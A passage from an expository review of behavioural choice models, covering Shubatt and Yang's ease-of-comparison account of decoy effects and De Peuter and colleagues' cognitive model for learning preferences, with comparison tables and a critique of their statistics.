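LESS, the robotics model described earlier, also treats similarity as a matter of degree, but uses it to divide choices among near-copies on a larger menu. Here, similarity makes a choice between two options more accurate.

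### How well ease of comparison predicts choices

Shubatt and Yang tested their model on three kinds of choice, including one between phone plans. Participants chose a plan for a customer whose data use they knew, and could earn more by finding the cheaper one. The researchers could therefore count mistakes without guessing at anyone's preferences. Participants chose the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when r was near 1, and about five times as often when r was lowest.

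The next table shows how much of the variation in choice rates between problems each model explained:

| Kind of choice | Problems | Ease of comparison | Leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 662 | 36% | 34% (relative thinking) |
| Payments at different dates | 1,097 | 89% | 79% (hyperbolic discounting) |
| Lotteries | Nearly 10,000 | 72% | 59% (cumulative prospect theory) |

In relative thinking, a given difference matters less when an attribute varies widely among the options. In hyperbolic discounting, people are more impatient about short delays than long ones, and in cumulative prospect theory, they distort probabilities.

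The researchers trained flexible statistical models on the same data to estimate how much of the variation any model could predict. Their own model captured over 90% of that predictable variation for payments and lotteries, which is a strong result. The evidence from phone plans is weaker, because there the model captured only 70% and did about as well as relative thinking. Combining the two models explained 42% of all the variation in the phone plan data, so each captures something the other misses. None of the rival models in the table sorts options into categories, so the comparison doesn't show whether graded similarity predicts better than nests.

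### Why a decoy works if comparisons are hard

The same account explains how a decoy can help without belonging to any category. Suppose a traveller can't tell whether hotel A or hotel B is better. The website adds hotel C, which is clearly worse than B but just as hard to compare with A. Three rankings remain possible, and she considers them equally likely:

- B, A, C
- B, C, A
- A, B, C

B comes first in two of the three rankings, and its average position is better than A's. She therefore chooses B every time, although without C she would have chosen between A and B at random. If A is the better hotel, the decoy has led her to the wrong choice. Real comparisons are rarely this one-sided, so Shubatt and Yang expect the effect to be smaller when people can partly compare A with B. They also predict the same effect if the website marks C "sold out", because the traveller learns from seeing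 C whether or not she can book it.

Including a sold-out hotel among the options would be a useful test for an analyst who suspects that people are choosing by category. Nobody can book that hotel, so it can't take choices from the other options. If including it still moves people towards option B, they are using it as information about B.

Difficult comparisons can reverse the ranking that an analyst infers from people's stated values. In Shubatt and Yang's paper, one lottery pays $23.50 with a probability of 19%, and another pays $4.75 with a probability of 94%. Both pay about $4.47 on average. In an experiment with 151 people, most chose the safer lottery from pairs like this one but gave the riskier one a higher cash value. Shubatt and Yang attribute this to a pull towards the middle of the list of prices used to value the lotteries, much as partition dependence pulls people towards an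 even split. The pull is stronger for the riskier lottery, which is harder to compare with cash.

When participants instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, they valued the safer one more highly. An analyst with only the cash values would have ranked the lotteries in the opposite order from people's direct choices. Asking for values on a second scale exposes the problem but doesn't show which answer is right, because the second scale biases answers in its own way.

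### A better prediction is not always a better inference

If people's choices depend on the other options, a model that includes such effects should recover their preferences better. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (NeurIPS 2024).

Their cognitive model assumes that a person has stable preferences but observes them with noise. She gets a rough impression of each option's total value. She also compares each pair of options on each attribute and registers "more", "less" or "about the same", sometimes wrongly. She then combines these impressions and chooses the option with the highest expected value. A decoy helps the option that beats it because the comparison adds evidence in that option's favour.

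Calculating the exact choice probabilities would take too long, so the researchers trained two neural networks to approximate them. One estimates the expected values from the noisy impressions, and the other uses those values to predict choices. The researchers also built an extended version in which the menu's average attributes can change the weight each attribute gets.

They compared both versions with the Bradley–Terry formula (extended to menus of more than two options) and two variants of it. In Bower and Balzano's variant, people look only at the attributes that differ most among the options. In Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, the weights of the attributes shift with the menu's averages. All the models had to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The score adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual choices, so lower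 is better:

| Data | Bradley–Terry | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Extended cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The extended cognitive model was best or joint best on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, which was about cars, the linear context logit did better, though not significantly better than the basic cognitive model. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few different sets of cars to train their networks. The improvements over Bradley–Terry are modest, at most 6.5% of the score.

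The voting districts allow a more direct test of the inferred preferences. Participants had chosen the more compact of two districts, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. The researchers inferred a utility function from the pairwise choices and checked how well it reproduced the rankings. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column converts it into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties:

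| Model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.162 | 58% |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.217 | 61% |
| Linear context logit | 0.286 | 64% |
| Cognitive model | 0.622 | 81% |
| Extended cognitive model | 0.525 | 76% |

The basic cognitive model predicted the held-back choices worse than the linear context logit but recovered the rankings far better. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have chosen the wrong one for inferring what people thought. The analyst could discover this only by checking the models against the separate rankings, because both models had learned from the same kind of choices.

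The advantage is large, but we should be cautious about its size. In this test, the researchers also used their knowledge of the cognitive model to steer it towards plausible parameter values, and they report that both this model and the linear context logit needed some constraint of this kind. They give p < 0.001 for the improvement, but a Wilcoxon test on six sets of rankings cannot produce a value that low. They may have treated the 25 repeated fits of each model as separate evidence. The task was also to judge how compact shapes are, so the result may not apply to what people want for themselves.

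The researchers also tested how quickly each model learns about one person, using rental property data with between 530 and 1,060 answers per participant. For each of 75 participants, each model chose 25 questions and then predicted the remaining answers. Both cognitive models predicted significantly better than the others from the first question onwards. The linear context logit can learn some of the same effects, but it needs more data because it starts without assumptions about them.

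The researchers also simulated engineers choosing among designs for a car's crash structure, and the cognitive model gave good recommendations after about ten questions. But the same model generated the simulated choices, so this shows only that the method works if people choose as the model assumes.

None of the five models in the comparison has categories. The closest feature is the cognitive model's "about the same" response, which ignores small differences on one attribute at a time. We therefore don't know whether a nested logit would have recovered the rankings better than the cognitive model or worse than Bradley–Terry. The car data would suit such a test, since each menu had six cars that an analyst could group by size or fuel type before looking at the choices. People would also need to rank some of the same cars separately, because predicting more of their choices would not show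 which model had inferred their preferences correctly.
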